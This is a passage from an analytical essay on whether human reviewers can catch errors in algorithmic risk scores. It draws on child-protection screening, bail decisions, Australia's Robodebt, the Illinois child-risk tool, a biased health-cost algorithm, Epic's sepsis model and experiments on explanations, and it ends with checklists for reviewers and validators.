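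Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They could open the family's records and had heard the caller, so they had two sources that the fault did not affect.

This evidence is unusually valuable because no agency would deliberately show its staff wrong scores for real families. It shows that the screeners' overrides were not random. But the researchers judged the displayed score against the corrected score, not against what later happened to the child. So the result shows that screeners could partly make up for a broken input, but not whether they would have improved on a working model.

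People may also catch errors in one direction more readily than in the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations that clerical mistakes had made too harsh or too lenient. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but for violent offences they were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient.

### Caseworkers who explained disagreement away

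*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines what caseworkers said when they looked at a score, which records of decisions don't show. In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers meet to decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. The county filmed some of these meetings soon after it introduced a new scoring tool, and the researchers analysed transcripts covering 207 reports. The teams could see a score for some of these reports, chosen at random.

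The score had the same scale and target as Allegheny's, but the screen also showed the percentage of children removed from home at each score. This was below 5 percent for scores under 9 and 35 percent for a score of 20. Teams were supposed to discuss the report and reach a view before looking at the score.

When the score agreed with the caseworkers' view, they took it as confirmation and moved on, and the researchers never saw them question it. They ignored scores in the middle of the scale. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". Another team, unsure whether to investigate, learned nothing from an 8, although the screen showed that fewer than one in twenty children with that score went into care. The caseworkers discussed only the number from 1 to 20, and they seem to have read its midpoint as an even chance.

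When a score contradicted their decision, caseworkers looked for a fault in the tool. Some of the faults they named were real. The tool did not use the new report, so its score could not reflect that a mother had just injured her child, or that a family was already seeing a social worker about the same problem. Other explanations were guesses. For example, caseworkers expected high scores for parents with criminal records, but the tool did not use criminal records. The caseworkers had received three hours of training, and some admitted that they had not read the materials.

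High scores changed only two decisions, both towards investigation. The researchers also found no significant link between scores and decisions across the reports, but the sample was too small to rule one out. The margin of error allows for odds of investigation about three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1.

The study covers one county in the first months of a new tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers would watch them. It doesn't follow the children, so it can't show whether the teams were right to keep their decisions. It does show how a correct override and a mistaken one can sound the same in a meeting. A caseworker may rightly say that the tool "doesn't know" something and still misjudge how much it matters.

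### Trials that gave some staff the score

The transcripts come from a larger randomised trial, which Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2025) report in full in *Algorithms and Decision-making*. Eiermann and colleagues describe the tool's effect as unexpectedly modest. Teams that saw the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports, but no less likely to close low-risk ones.

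*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) found much larger benefits in another trial, which randomised child protection workers' access to an algorithm as they decided which reports to investigate. In a sample of 4,681, access reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21 percent. Admissions related to maltreatment fell most among disadvantaged groups, and the agency's surveillance of Black children also decreased.

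Hospital admissions are a better test than removals from home, because the agency does not decide who goes to hospital. The workers' notes suggest that the improvement came partly from the algorithm shifting their attention to information that complemented it. If so, the workers did roughly what supporters of the third view recommend. But the notes are weaker evidence than the trial itself. Also, Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, who lead the wider programme that includes the trial, helped to build the Allegheny tool.

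The trial compared workers who had the algorithm with workers who didn't, and it had no group of families for whom the algorithm decided alone. Grimon and Mills calculate that people and the algorithm together would outperform full automation in both efficiency and fairness, but they base this on a model of what would have happened, not on random assignment.

A third child protection trial supports the same conclusion. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) followed 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw a risk score alongside the usual records placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, while little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no sign that racial gaps had widened. The fall in reports is encouraging and may mean that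 the services protected the children, but reports could also have fallen because children in foster care no longer lived with the parents whom a neighbour or teacher might report.

In a randomised trial with a single judge, an algorithm's pretrial risk assessments did not make the judge's decisions about whether to require cash bail more accurate, and the algorithm alone did worse than the judge (Harvard Gazette, 2024). Researchers including Kosuke Imai of Harvard gave the judge the assessment in some cases and withheld it in others. In a later analysis, they compared the decisions of the judge alone, the judge with the algorithm, and the algorithm alone.

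The comparison between the judge with and without the algorithm is the more secure of the two, because chance determined which cases came with an assessment. The algorithm alone is harder to evaluate, because the judge required bail from some defendants whom the algorithm would have released without bail, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. The result also concerns only one judge. If about one bail judge in ten can beat an algorithm, as in the mid-Atlantic city, this judge may be one of them. A court that planned to rely on the trial would need to know whether its other judges are as good.

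### Recommendations and the fear of blame

All these tools give people information, but most also recommend a decision, and the recommendation can change what people decide even when it adds no information. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in Kentucky to separate the two effects. Bail judges there received recommendations in some cases and not in others, while the scores stayed the same. In marginal cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. For example, if judges would have been lenient in 30 of 100 such cases without the recommendation, they were lenient in about 40 with it.

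The judges had no new reason to think these defendants safer. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. According to an earlier abstract of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, everyone can see the mistake if a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, but a judge who followed a recommendation has "reputational cover".

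A short calculation shows how this could work. Let p be the judge's estimate of the chance that a defendant will commit a violent crime if she releases him. Let B be the cost to her if he does, including the blame, and let D be the cost of detaining someone who would have caused no trouble. She does better to release him when:

p × B < (1 − p) × D, which is the same as p < D / (B + D)

If D is 1 and B is 9, the judge releases anyone whose risk is below 10 percent. If the algorithm recommends release and she can point to that afterwards, B might fall to 4, and she would release anyone below 20 percent. If the algorithm recommends detention and she releases him anyway, B might rise to 19, and she would release only people below 5 percent. A defendant whose risk she puts at 15 percent would therefore stay in jail if there were no recommendation and go home if the algorithm recommended release,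 even though her estimate of his risk is the same in both cases.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* develops this idea into a general model in which people treat a recommendation as a default and face a penalty for departing from it. One example is a doctor who fears the consequences of deviating from recommended procedures. Agencies may also want protection from blame. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, observe that public officials adopt algorithms partly to justify difficult decisions.

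In child protection, closing a report about a child who is later badly hurt is a highly visible mistake, while a needless investigation rarely makes the news. Fear of blame should therefore make staff more willing to override a low score than a high one. The Douglas County transcripts fit this pattern, since both changed decisions went towards investigation, and one team worried that a supervisor would overturn its choice to close a report "because of the score". Two cases are too few to prove much, but the larger trial also found its effect among high-risk reports.

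Fear of blame does not fully explain the judges' overrides. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city released defendants in more than half of the cases where the algorithm recommended detention, which they would rarely have done if fear of blame dominated. They also disagreed with one another. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that courts had expected risk assessments to reduce jailing sharply, but later research found small reductions or none, largely because judges followed the tools so unevenly. In one study they cite, judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which widened the racial gap in detention.

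*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child abuse hotline workers, found that newer staff followed the scores more closely than colleagues who had made these decisions before the tool was introduced. Senior staff sent more reports for investigation, even at the same score. They may have known more or kept old habits, or newer staff may have felt less able to defend an override. The pattern alone doesn't show which group made better decisions, and in the bail study, experience did not predict skill.

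An agency can't use its override rate to measure what its staff know. Some overrides reflect private information, but some reviewers who doubt a score leave it unchanged because they don't want to answer for their doubts.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what each team compared.

| Study | Comparison | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Angelova and colleagues | Judges who saw the algorithm, against the algorithm alone | Missed court dates and new arrests |
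| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Decisions on wrong scores, against decisions on right ones | Agreement with the corrected score |
| Grimon and Mills | Workers with the algorithm, against workers without it | Hospital admissions |
| Baron and colleagues | Supervisors with a score, against supervisors without one | Later reports of maltreatment |
| The trial in Harvard Gazette | One judge with and without the algorithm, and the algorithm alone | Accuracy of decisions on cash bail |

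Only the two bail studies compare people's decisions with the algorithm's own. The child protection trials by Grimon and Mills and by Baron and colleagues show that workers decide better with a score than without one. Those workers might still have done worse than the score by itself, as clinicians did in four of the seven studies that Campagner and colleagues collected, so the trials are not evidence that overrides help. Judges may also decide better with a tool than without one, even though most bail judges' overrides fail.

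The quality of reviewers' private information also varies. Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city generally decided from the written report, before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes and in which they rarely asked the defendant anything. Most of what they knew beyond the algorithm's inputs was a few more lines on the same page. A child protection worker has the allegation itself, which the Douglas County tool did not use, and may know the family. She has more to add than a bail judge with a report, although she can misuse it just as easily.

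Feedback may also matter. A bail judge hears about it when a released defendant commits a terrible crime, and the weaker judges overreacted to such news. She never learns that someone she detained would have come to court, so she learns to fear only mistaken releases. Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges which defendants they released went on to commit misconduct, so that they can learn which private facts are relevant. None of these studies tested such feedback, and the hiring managers who overruled a test did badly even though they could soon see which hires had left.

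Incentives could make overrides better or worse. A judge who overrides to avoid blame adds errors even if she predicts well. Someone with a personal stake in being right may override for better reasons. Angelova and colleagues cite research by Finkelstein and others, who found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more. But they also cite Abaluck and others, who found no measurable justification for most of doctors' departures from the guidelines when treating patients with an irregular heartbeat.

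The last difference is the outcome that researchers count. In the bail study, the law gave the judges and the algorithm the same goal, so it was fair to judge both by missed court dates and arrests. Child protection tools predict removal from home, while caseworkers decide whether an investigation would help. One Douglas County team closed a report with a score of 19, reasoning that the boy had food and soap and had eventually got home from school. Researchers who count removals would conclude that the score was right if the county later removed him, but they would count the override as a success if he stayed at home and went hungry without anyone reporting it.

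## Which wrong assumptions a reviewer can detect from one case

A reviewer can correct an error only if she can see some sign of it. The Allegheny screeners who doubted the wrongly displayed scores could open the families' records and find what the tool had missed. But they could not have learned from any family's record that the model predicts removal from home and not harm.

In four documented failures, some faults were visible in a single file, while others appeared only when someone compared many. A few payslips were enough to expose the faulty rule behind Australia's Robodebt scheme, and some outputs of an Illinois child protection tool were obviously absurd. But researchers had to compare large numbers of patients to find what was wrong with an American health care algorithm and a hospital model for sepsis.

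### A year's income divided by 26

Australia pays income support every fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. In 2016 the Department of Human Services launched an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had under-reported their earnings. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system took a person's annual earnings from tax records, spread them evenly over the fortnights, and compared this average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher and the person couldn't explain the difference, the department demanded repayment. Robodebt applied a fixed rule and did not estimate a risk, but like a score, it relied on a hidden assumption, which was that people earn the same amount every fortnight.

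A simplified example shows how this creates a false debt. Suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight, and a claimant can earn $100 a fortnight before losing 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. A woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefit. Then she loses her job, claims the benefit for 13 fortnights, and truthfully reports no income.

| | What happened | What the rule assumed |
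|---|---|---|
| Earnings in the year | $13,000 | $13,000 |
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | $500 | $300 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $3,900 |
| Benefit paid | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| Debt | $0 | $2,600 |

The rule could also make a debt too small. If she had claimed all year and hidden her wages, she would owe $5,850, but averaging would put the debt at $5,200. Overestimates and underestimates partly cancel when debts are added together, so the department could not have judged the rule by whether the total looked plausible.

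Anyone who had the woman's payslips and knew the rule would see the mistake at once. Glenn (2017), then Australia's acting Ombudsman, describes real cases like hers in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*. Mr S, a casual security guard, said he had claimed benefit only when he had no work, yet the system calculated a debt of $3,777.43. He had confirmed his annual income online because the figure was correct, without being clearly told that the system would average it. After he asked for a reassessment and updated his earnings, the debt fell to zero. Another claimant's debt fell from $2,203.24 to $332.21 once a specialist used her payslips.

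A reviewer can still miss a fault when the evidence is in the file. Tax records showed Ms H working for one business for a whole year, although she said she had left in November. She sent bank statements and her employment contract, but a compliance officer decided she had worked there all year. The department later accepted this was a mistake, and her debt of $5,874.53 fell to zero.

Most cases no longer had a reviewer. Under the old process, staff investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year, but the department expected to handle about 783,000 in 2016–17. It also stopped using its legal powers to get payroll records from employers, so people had to find payslips up to six years old, sometimes from firms that had closed.

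A reviewer could not tell from individual files how many debts were wrong. Glenn asked whether the department had modelled how many would be too high, and it had not. He advised it to test a sizeable sample, but he concluded that the debts were accurate on the information the department held. That standard was too weak, because the department did not hold the payslips that would have disproved the average. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that an official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during his investigation. The department kept averaging incomes until shortly after September 2019, when the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of the process did not comply with social security law. The government later cancelled the debts based on averaging and repaid the money it had collected.

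Someone who knew how people on benefits earn their living could doubt the averaging rule without seeing a case file. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, warned about it in 2017. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* quotes his reaction at the time: "they can't possibly have done that".

### Children with a 100 percent chance of harm

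The Illinois Department of Children and Family Services paid for a tool called Rapid Safety Feedback, which scored children from 1 to 100 after someone reported abuse. The department described the score as the child's risk of death or severe injury within two years. *DCFS says it’s scrapping predictive analytics program* (Miller, 2017) quotes the Chicago Tribune's finding that more than 4,100 children had scores of 90 percent or more. The tool gave 369 of them, all under nine, a 100 percent chance of death or severe injury.

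A caseworker could reject a score of 100 percent from a single file, because nothing in a family's records makes a child's death or serious injury certain. A single outcome can also disprove a probability of 100 percent, as it can a probability of zero, but no other. If one of the 369 children given 100 percent was unharmed after two years, the score was wrong for that child. A score of 90 percent is harder to reject from one file, because that child may be in extreme danger. The total gives more reason for doubt, because if the scores were right, at least 3,690 of the 4,100 children who scored 90 percent or higher would be killed or severely injured within two years.

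Eckerd Connects, the non-profit that supplied the tool, replied that the scores showed how closely a child's record matched those of children who had died or suffered severe maltreatment, not the probability of harm. It admitted that the wording on the state's screens was confusing and said it had corrected it.

A child's records can closely resemble those of children who were harmed even when the child's own risk is low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 100,000 reported children suffer such harm, and that 90 of those 100 have a certain pattern in their records. If 2 percent of the other children also have the pattern, that adds 1,998 children, and about 4 percent of the 2,088 with the pattern will come to harm. A caseworker who mistook the 90 percent figure for the risk to a child with the pattern would overstate that risk about twentyfold.

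Eckerd Connects also pointed out that the 4,100 children were less than 3 percent of the more than 150,000 cases it had analysed. That is a reasonable defence of a tool that only ranks children, since an agency might well want experienced staff to look again at the top 3 percent. But a caseworker can't tell from one file whether the ranking is any good.

The Associated Press (2017) reported that the department's director ended the programme in December 2017 because it "didn't seem to be predicting much". Semaj Crosby, a 17-month-old who was found dead at home after at least ten abuse investigations, had not received a high score. A few deaths among children with low scores do not prove that a model is bad, because a low risk is not zero. But the Tribune found data entry errors in two cases where the tool had failed to flag a child. The tool also did not link investigations of a child to those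 of siblings or other adults in the home. A caseworker who knew about a sibling's case could have noticed this gap if the screen had listed the investigations the tool had counted.

She could not have seen how often such gaps occurred. The Illinois Auditor General's *Performance Audit of DCFS Investigations of Abuse and Neglect* (2019) found more than 8,000 instances in which one child had several identity numbers, though it did not test the tool. By July 2018 the department had also expunged almost two-thirds of the investigations from the previous three financial years, hiding or removing most of the information about allegations it had not confirmed. A family's earlier reports might therefore be missing from both the model's data and the caseworker's screen.

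### Patients whose care cost less

Many American health systems have used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. Its developers trained it to predict the cost of a patient's care, assuming that sicker patients cost more. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported that the algorithm gave Black patients the same risk level as white patients who were less ill. Black patients had less access to care, so their treatment had cost less.

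Two hypothetical patients have the same heart and kidney disease. One sees specialists regularly and his care costs $12,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and his care costs $7,000. A model that predicted costs perfectly would give the second patient the lower score. His diagnoses and bills would be correct, and next year's bills would match the prediction. His doctor might think the score was low for someone so ill, but she could explain one such case in many ways. As *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out, clinicians may not have known that a Black patient's low score could reflect a lack of treatment.

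Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing how ill Black and white patients with the same score were. According to *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*, they calculated that correcting it would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5. They studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

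Testing the model against its own target would not have exposed this fault, because the model could predict costs well and still misjudge need. Validators need to compare the scores with a second, separately measured outcome, as the Allegheny developers did with hospital records. But a doctor could have questioned the target before seeing any patient if the screen had shown "expected cost of care" instead of "risk". She could not have known from that label how much the wrong target distorted the scores.

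### A sepsis model in unfamiliar hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a company that sells electronic record software, released a model that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first version as a regression with fixed weights. Hundreds of hospitals therefore relied on the assumption that weights fitted to other hospitals' patients would suit their own. Their staff saw a score between 0 and 100, and an alert when the score passed a threshold.

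In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues compared the scores with what happened to patients at the University of Michigan's hospital and found that the model performed poorly. Other researchers tested it elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that its accuracy in these outside tests ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

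A doctor could hardly have discovered this from one patient, because even a good sepsis model raises many false alarms. Suppose a hospital expects 25 percent of alerts to be right, but only 12 percent are. The hospital then expects 75 percent of alerts to be false, when 88 percent are. One false alarm therefore multiplies the odds that the model is worse than expected by only 88/75, or about 1.2. A hundred alerts provide much stronger evidence, because if the hospital's figure were right, 12 or fewer would be correct only about once in 1,000 times.

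Doctors could partly detect one weakness from a single case. The first version used antibiotics as a predictor, but doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis. A doctor who received an alert just after placing such an order could see that it contained no new information. Someone had to compare the timing of alerts across many patients to learn how much of the model's apparent accuracy came from late ones.

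Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It did better than the first version on every measure at all four, with accuracy between 0.82 and 0.92. However, the same score still meant different things in different places:

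| Health system | Threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases | Share of flagged visits that led to sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% |

With these thresholds, a score of 30 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. A doctor who moved between them could not discover this difference from a patient's chart. But she could check whether the patient's blood count has come back, because without it the new version is unreliable in the first hour. At Michigan, the researchers had to exclude 30 percent of sepsis cases for this reason.

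The comparison may make the model look better than it is. The researchers counted a case as sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics, and an alert might have prompted staff to do both. All four systems had also tuned the model first, so the results don't show how well it would perform without tuning. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations still used the original version.

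### What one file can show

Whether a reviewer can detect a wrong assumption from one case depends mainly on what the assumption is about. A single document can disprove an assumption about a particular fact, such as what a woman earned in March, but testing an assumption about a rate, such as how often alerts are right, requires many outcomes.

| Assumption | What one file can show | What takes many files |
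|---|---|---|
| The records are right and complete | Another man's jail sentence, or a missing investigation of a sibling | How often records are wrong, and for whom |
| A rule about the inputs is true | A payslip that contradicts the average | How many decisions the rule distorts |
| The number is a probability | An impossible figure, such as certain death or injury | Whether 90 percent means 90 percent |
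| The target is what matters | Little, unless the display names the target | Whether people with the same score have the same need |
| The model suits this place and time | An obvious difference from the training data | Its accuracy here and this year |
| The model treats groups alike | Almost nothing | How groups with the same score compare |

Several entries in the middle column depend on disclosure of what the tool uses and how. Mr S had the right facts but didn't know the rule, and a caseworker can't notice that an investigation is missing without a list of the ones the tool used. Feature transparency would help the caseworker, but it would not have helped Mr S, who knew that the system used his annual income but not how.

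Comparing many files reveals a difference between groups but may not explain it. A critical Defector article on New York City's child protection agency describes a risk score based on cases from 2013 and 2014. The agency's own audit found "substantial variation across race/ethnic groups", which the agency attributes partly to real differences in risk and partly to bias. A caseworker reviewing one family's case could not have found the variation or determined its cause.

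An experienced reviewer sees many files and may sense that something has changed. But she usually sees cases selected for her, so her suspicion is a reason for a validator to run a test, not for her to change scores.

### Questions for the reviewer and the validator

A reviewer can work through five questions:

- What does the score predict? She should learn this before her first case. A hotline screener should be able to answer "removal from home within two years".
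- Are this person's inputs right? She should check the facts most likely to change the decision, and where possible ask the person. If one is wrong, someone should correct the record and run the model again, so that she doesn't have to guess how far to move the score.
- Is this person unlike the training population? A family that moved to the county last month may have a low score only because its records are short.
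- What is missing? This could be a fact the model never uses, such as a new threat, or one it should have used, such as a blood test that has not come back.
- Could the output be true? If a screen gives a child a 100 percent chance of serious injury, she should report it to whoever runs the system.

Whoever validates the system has a different list:

- Is the target a fair stand-in for what the agency cares about? *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes this question for health care models. The validator should test the scores against a second outcome.
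- Do the rules that prepare the data hold for the people they cover? A random sample of payslips would have tested Robodebt's.
- Are records missing or duplicated, and does this happen more often to some people than others?
- Is the model accurate here and now, at the threshold that staff actually use?
- Do people in different groups who have the same score also have similar outcomes and needs?
- Do the inputs measure risk, or only contact with an institution? The same checklist mentions a stroke model that used sinusitis and colon cancer screening as predictors, probably because they mark people who see doctors often.
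- Does the display describe the number correctly?

Reviewers who are given both lists will probably answer the second one poorly. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended documenting the assumptions behind such measures, opening the rules of automated systems to independent experts, and considering a public body to audit them.

### Using overrides to find faults in the system

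The validator can learn from reviewers if they record why they disagree with a score, as the OCC once asked banks to do. Each record should include the score, the disputed fact, the reviewer's evidence and, later, the outcome. Reviewers should also record any doubts when they follow a recommendation, since a recommendation can change decisions without adding evidence, as happened in Kentucky.

Different patterns call for different checks:

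| Pattern in the overrides | Possible cause | What the validator should check |
|---|---|---|
| Many reviewers dispute the same input | Faulty records or a false rule | Original documents for a random sample |
| Reviewers often raise scores for one group | A wrong target, or the reviewers' own bias | Needs and outcomes of people with the same score |
| Overrides rise suddenly after a certain date | A broken data feed or changed conditions | Inputs and accuracy before and after that date |
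| One reviewer overrides far more than others | Her private information, her habits or her caseload | Her results on comparable cases |

In an invented example, screeners report in 400 cases that the alleged perpetrator has left the home. The model gives these children an average removal risk of 40 percent, which predicts about 160 removals. If only 120 children are removed, the gap of 40 is about four times the standard error of √(400 × 0.4 × 0.6), or 9.8, which is too large to attribute to chance. The developers should then test whether adding the perpetrator's departure improves the model. If 158 children are removed, that fact probably adds little to what the model already uses.

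The validator has to compare families about whom the county made the same decision, since closing a case also makes removal less likely. She must also look beyond the disputed cases. If 700 of 1,000 people who challenge a debt prove that it is wrong, the share of all debts that are wrong could be lower than 70 percent, because people with false debts have more reason to complain. It could also be higher than complaints suggest, since many people never reply. Glenn therefore advised the department to sample people who had not responded, as well as those who had gone online or made contact in other ways.

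Robodebt also shows that tribunals can correct many individual decisions without anyone fixing the rule behind them. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, tribunals rejected the use of averaging in many cases, but the scheme continued until 2019. The Royal Commission recommended that the government identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officials. It also wanted managers to review and respond to feedback from frontline staff. These proposals are sensible, but they will work only if someone who receives the reports has the power to stop the system.

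Even a good record of overrides covers only the cases that somebody reviews. If a hospital asks its doctors to review only patients with high scores, they will never object to a low score given to a sick patient whose care has cost little. The validator has to find those patients by checking how ill the low-scoring patients are.

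## Whether explanations help reviewers find errors

A screener who sees only "High Risk Protocol" has almost nothing to check. Designers could also show her why the tool flagged the family, and supporters of the second view assume she could then judge those reasons. Researchers have tested this assumption by giving people AI advice that is sometimes wrong, with and without an explanation, and counting how often they notice the errors.

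### Four things a screen can show

People use the word "explanation" for several kinds of display, and each gives a reviewer something different to check. On the hotline, they might look like this:

| What the screen shows | Example | What the screener can check |
|---|---|---|
| Factors that moved the score | "Jail record: large increase; reports in the past year: small increase" | Whether the jail record belongs to this father |
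| A written rationale | A paragraph arguing that the father's past and the recent reports call for an investigation | Whether its facts are true and its argument makes sense to her |
| The underlying evidence | The jail record and the earlier reports | Names, dates and details |
| A statement of uncertainty | "This family has few records, so the score is less reliable" | Nothing directly, but it may tell her to look harder |

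A list of factors gives reviewers more information than feature transparency does, because it shows how much each input moved a particular family's score. A written rationale gives reasons to accept the recommendation, but it may not describe how the system reached it.

### Why a maze is easier to check than a risk score

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets a person verify the answer with less effort than solving the problem herself. In their main example, an AI has to say whether any path leads from the entrance of a maze to the exit. If it answers only "yes", a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the path, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

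Let s be the time she needs to solve a maze, v the time she needs to check a drawn path, and a the share of mazes for which the AI draws a valid one. If she checks every path and solves the maze only when the check fails, her average time is:

v + (1 − a) × s

Checking the AI's path first, and solving the maze herself only if the path is wrong, saves a person time on average whenever checking takes less time than solving multiplied by the AI's accuracy. With invented figures of 60 seconds to solve a maze, 10 seconds to check a path and an AI that is right 70 percent of the time, she needs 28 seconds on average instead of 60.

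When answers are easy to check, even a very inaccurate AI can help. Fok and Weld imagine a person who identifies images correctly 80 percent of the time and an AI that does so 10 percent of the time. Suppose she always recognises the AI's correct answers, accepts those and works out the rest herself. She is then right 82 percent of the time (10 + 0.9 × 80).

When a model predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, its explanation might list his age and previous arrests as the main reasons for a high score. A judge can confirm both facts, but she can't determine from them whether he will reoffend, because that depends partly on things that have not happened yet. This would be true even if the list described the model's calculation perfectly.

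Such a list can also mislead her into accepting a wrong score because the reasons sound plausible. On the hotline, several recent reports would sound like a good reason to investigate even if the child was safe. A screener might also dismiss a correct score because a reason looks odd, such as that Medicaid had paid for the child's birth, and she would then have to judge the case from scratch.

Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier experiments to support their argument. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. Only three of the other 24 showed this gain, and in those three, people also achieved it when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The difference is large, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. The five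 successes also came from mazes and question-answering tasks, not decisions about people.

Their argument concerns whether a person can verify the answer, so it doesn't rule out a more modest use for explanations. A screener could use a list of the factors behind a score to decide which of the tool's 126 inputs to check first. If another man's jail sentence had raised the score, she could find the mistake even if she couldn't verify the prediction.

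### Highlighted words and heatmaps

Early studies often found that explanations made people more accurate. But the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people, so anything that made them agree with it would have raised their accuracy. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Its 1,626 participants, recruited online, judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of each task.

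Everyone who had help saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was highlighting on the words that had most influenced the AI, and for the logic questions it was a short written argument. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw only the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 percent of the time, and those who also saw the highlighted words 88 percent. Explanations made no significant difference in any of the three tasks.

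On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled. On the book reviews, however, people caught slightly more errors with the highlights, perhaps because most of the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot. People also liked explanations more than the effect on their accuracy justified. Among people judging beer reviews, 70 percent of those shown highlights chosen by a person found the AI useful, compared with 57 percent of those shown no highlights. An agency that only asks its staff whether explanations help could therefore get a misleading answer.

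*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a more demanding test with 457 clinicians in 13 American states. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. The researchers gave them predictions from an ordinary AI model for three patients and from a deliberately biased one for another three. One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used.

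| What the clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

When the models were biased, the benefit of the heatmaps was small enough to be due to chance. The margin of error ranges from a 2.7-point loss to a 7.2-point gain, so the heatmaps may have helped somewhat, but they did not bring clinicians back to their unaided accuracy. Some heatmaps did show signs of the bias by highlighting low bone density, which is common in old age and irrelevant to these diagnoses. But to spot the bias, a clinician had to understand what a bright patch over a bone meant and then infer that the model was responding to age. A validator could have found it more easily by comparing the model's predictions for patients aged 79 and 81.

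Another experiment suggests that heatmaps add little even when the AI is good. According to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5 percent accuracy on their own and 87.7 percent with an AI's prediction. Adding a heatmap of the pixels that mattered most to the prediction raised accuracy to 88.5 percent, which was not a significant improvement.

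Some studies, such as *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, report a benefit from explanations. But that study tested only correct advice, so explanations could raise accuracy just by making clinicians agree more often. The result doesn't show whether clinicians would notice bad advice.

### Making people decide first

One possible reason for these failures is that people don't think hard about explanations. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tried to change this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with "cognitive forcing", which means designing a system so that people have to think about the case themselves. For example, the system may hide the AI's answer until a person has given their own. People followed wrong AI advice significantly less often with cognitive forcing than with ordinary explanations.

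However, the researchers found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and liked it. The benefits also went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. An agency that introduced such a design could expect complaints, and the design might be least helpful to the reviewers who need it most.

A reviewer who judges a case before seeing the system's answer also has a view of her own to defend. The radiologists in the knee-scan study and the caseworkers in Douglas County were meant to judge first, and both groups usually kept their view when the system contradicted it. Judging first can stop a reviewer from copying a bad recommendation, but she still needs a way to tell whether she or the system is wrong.

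### Sources, passages and documents

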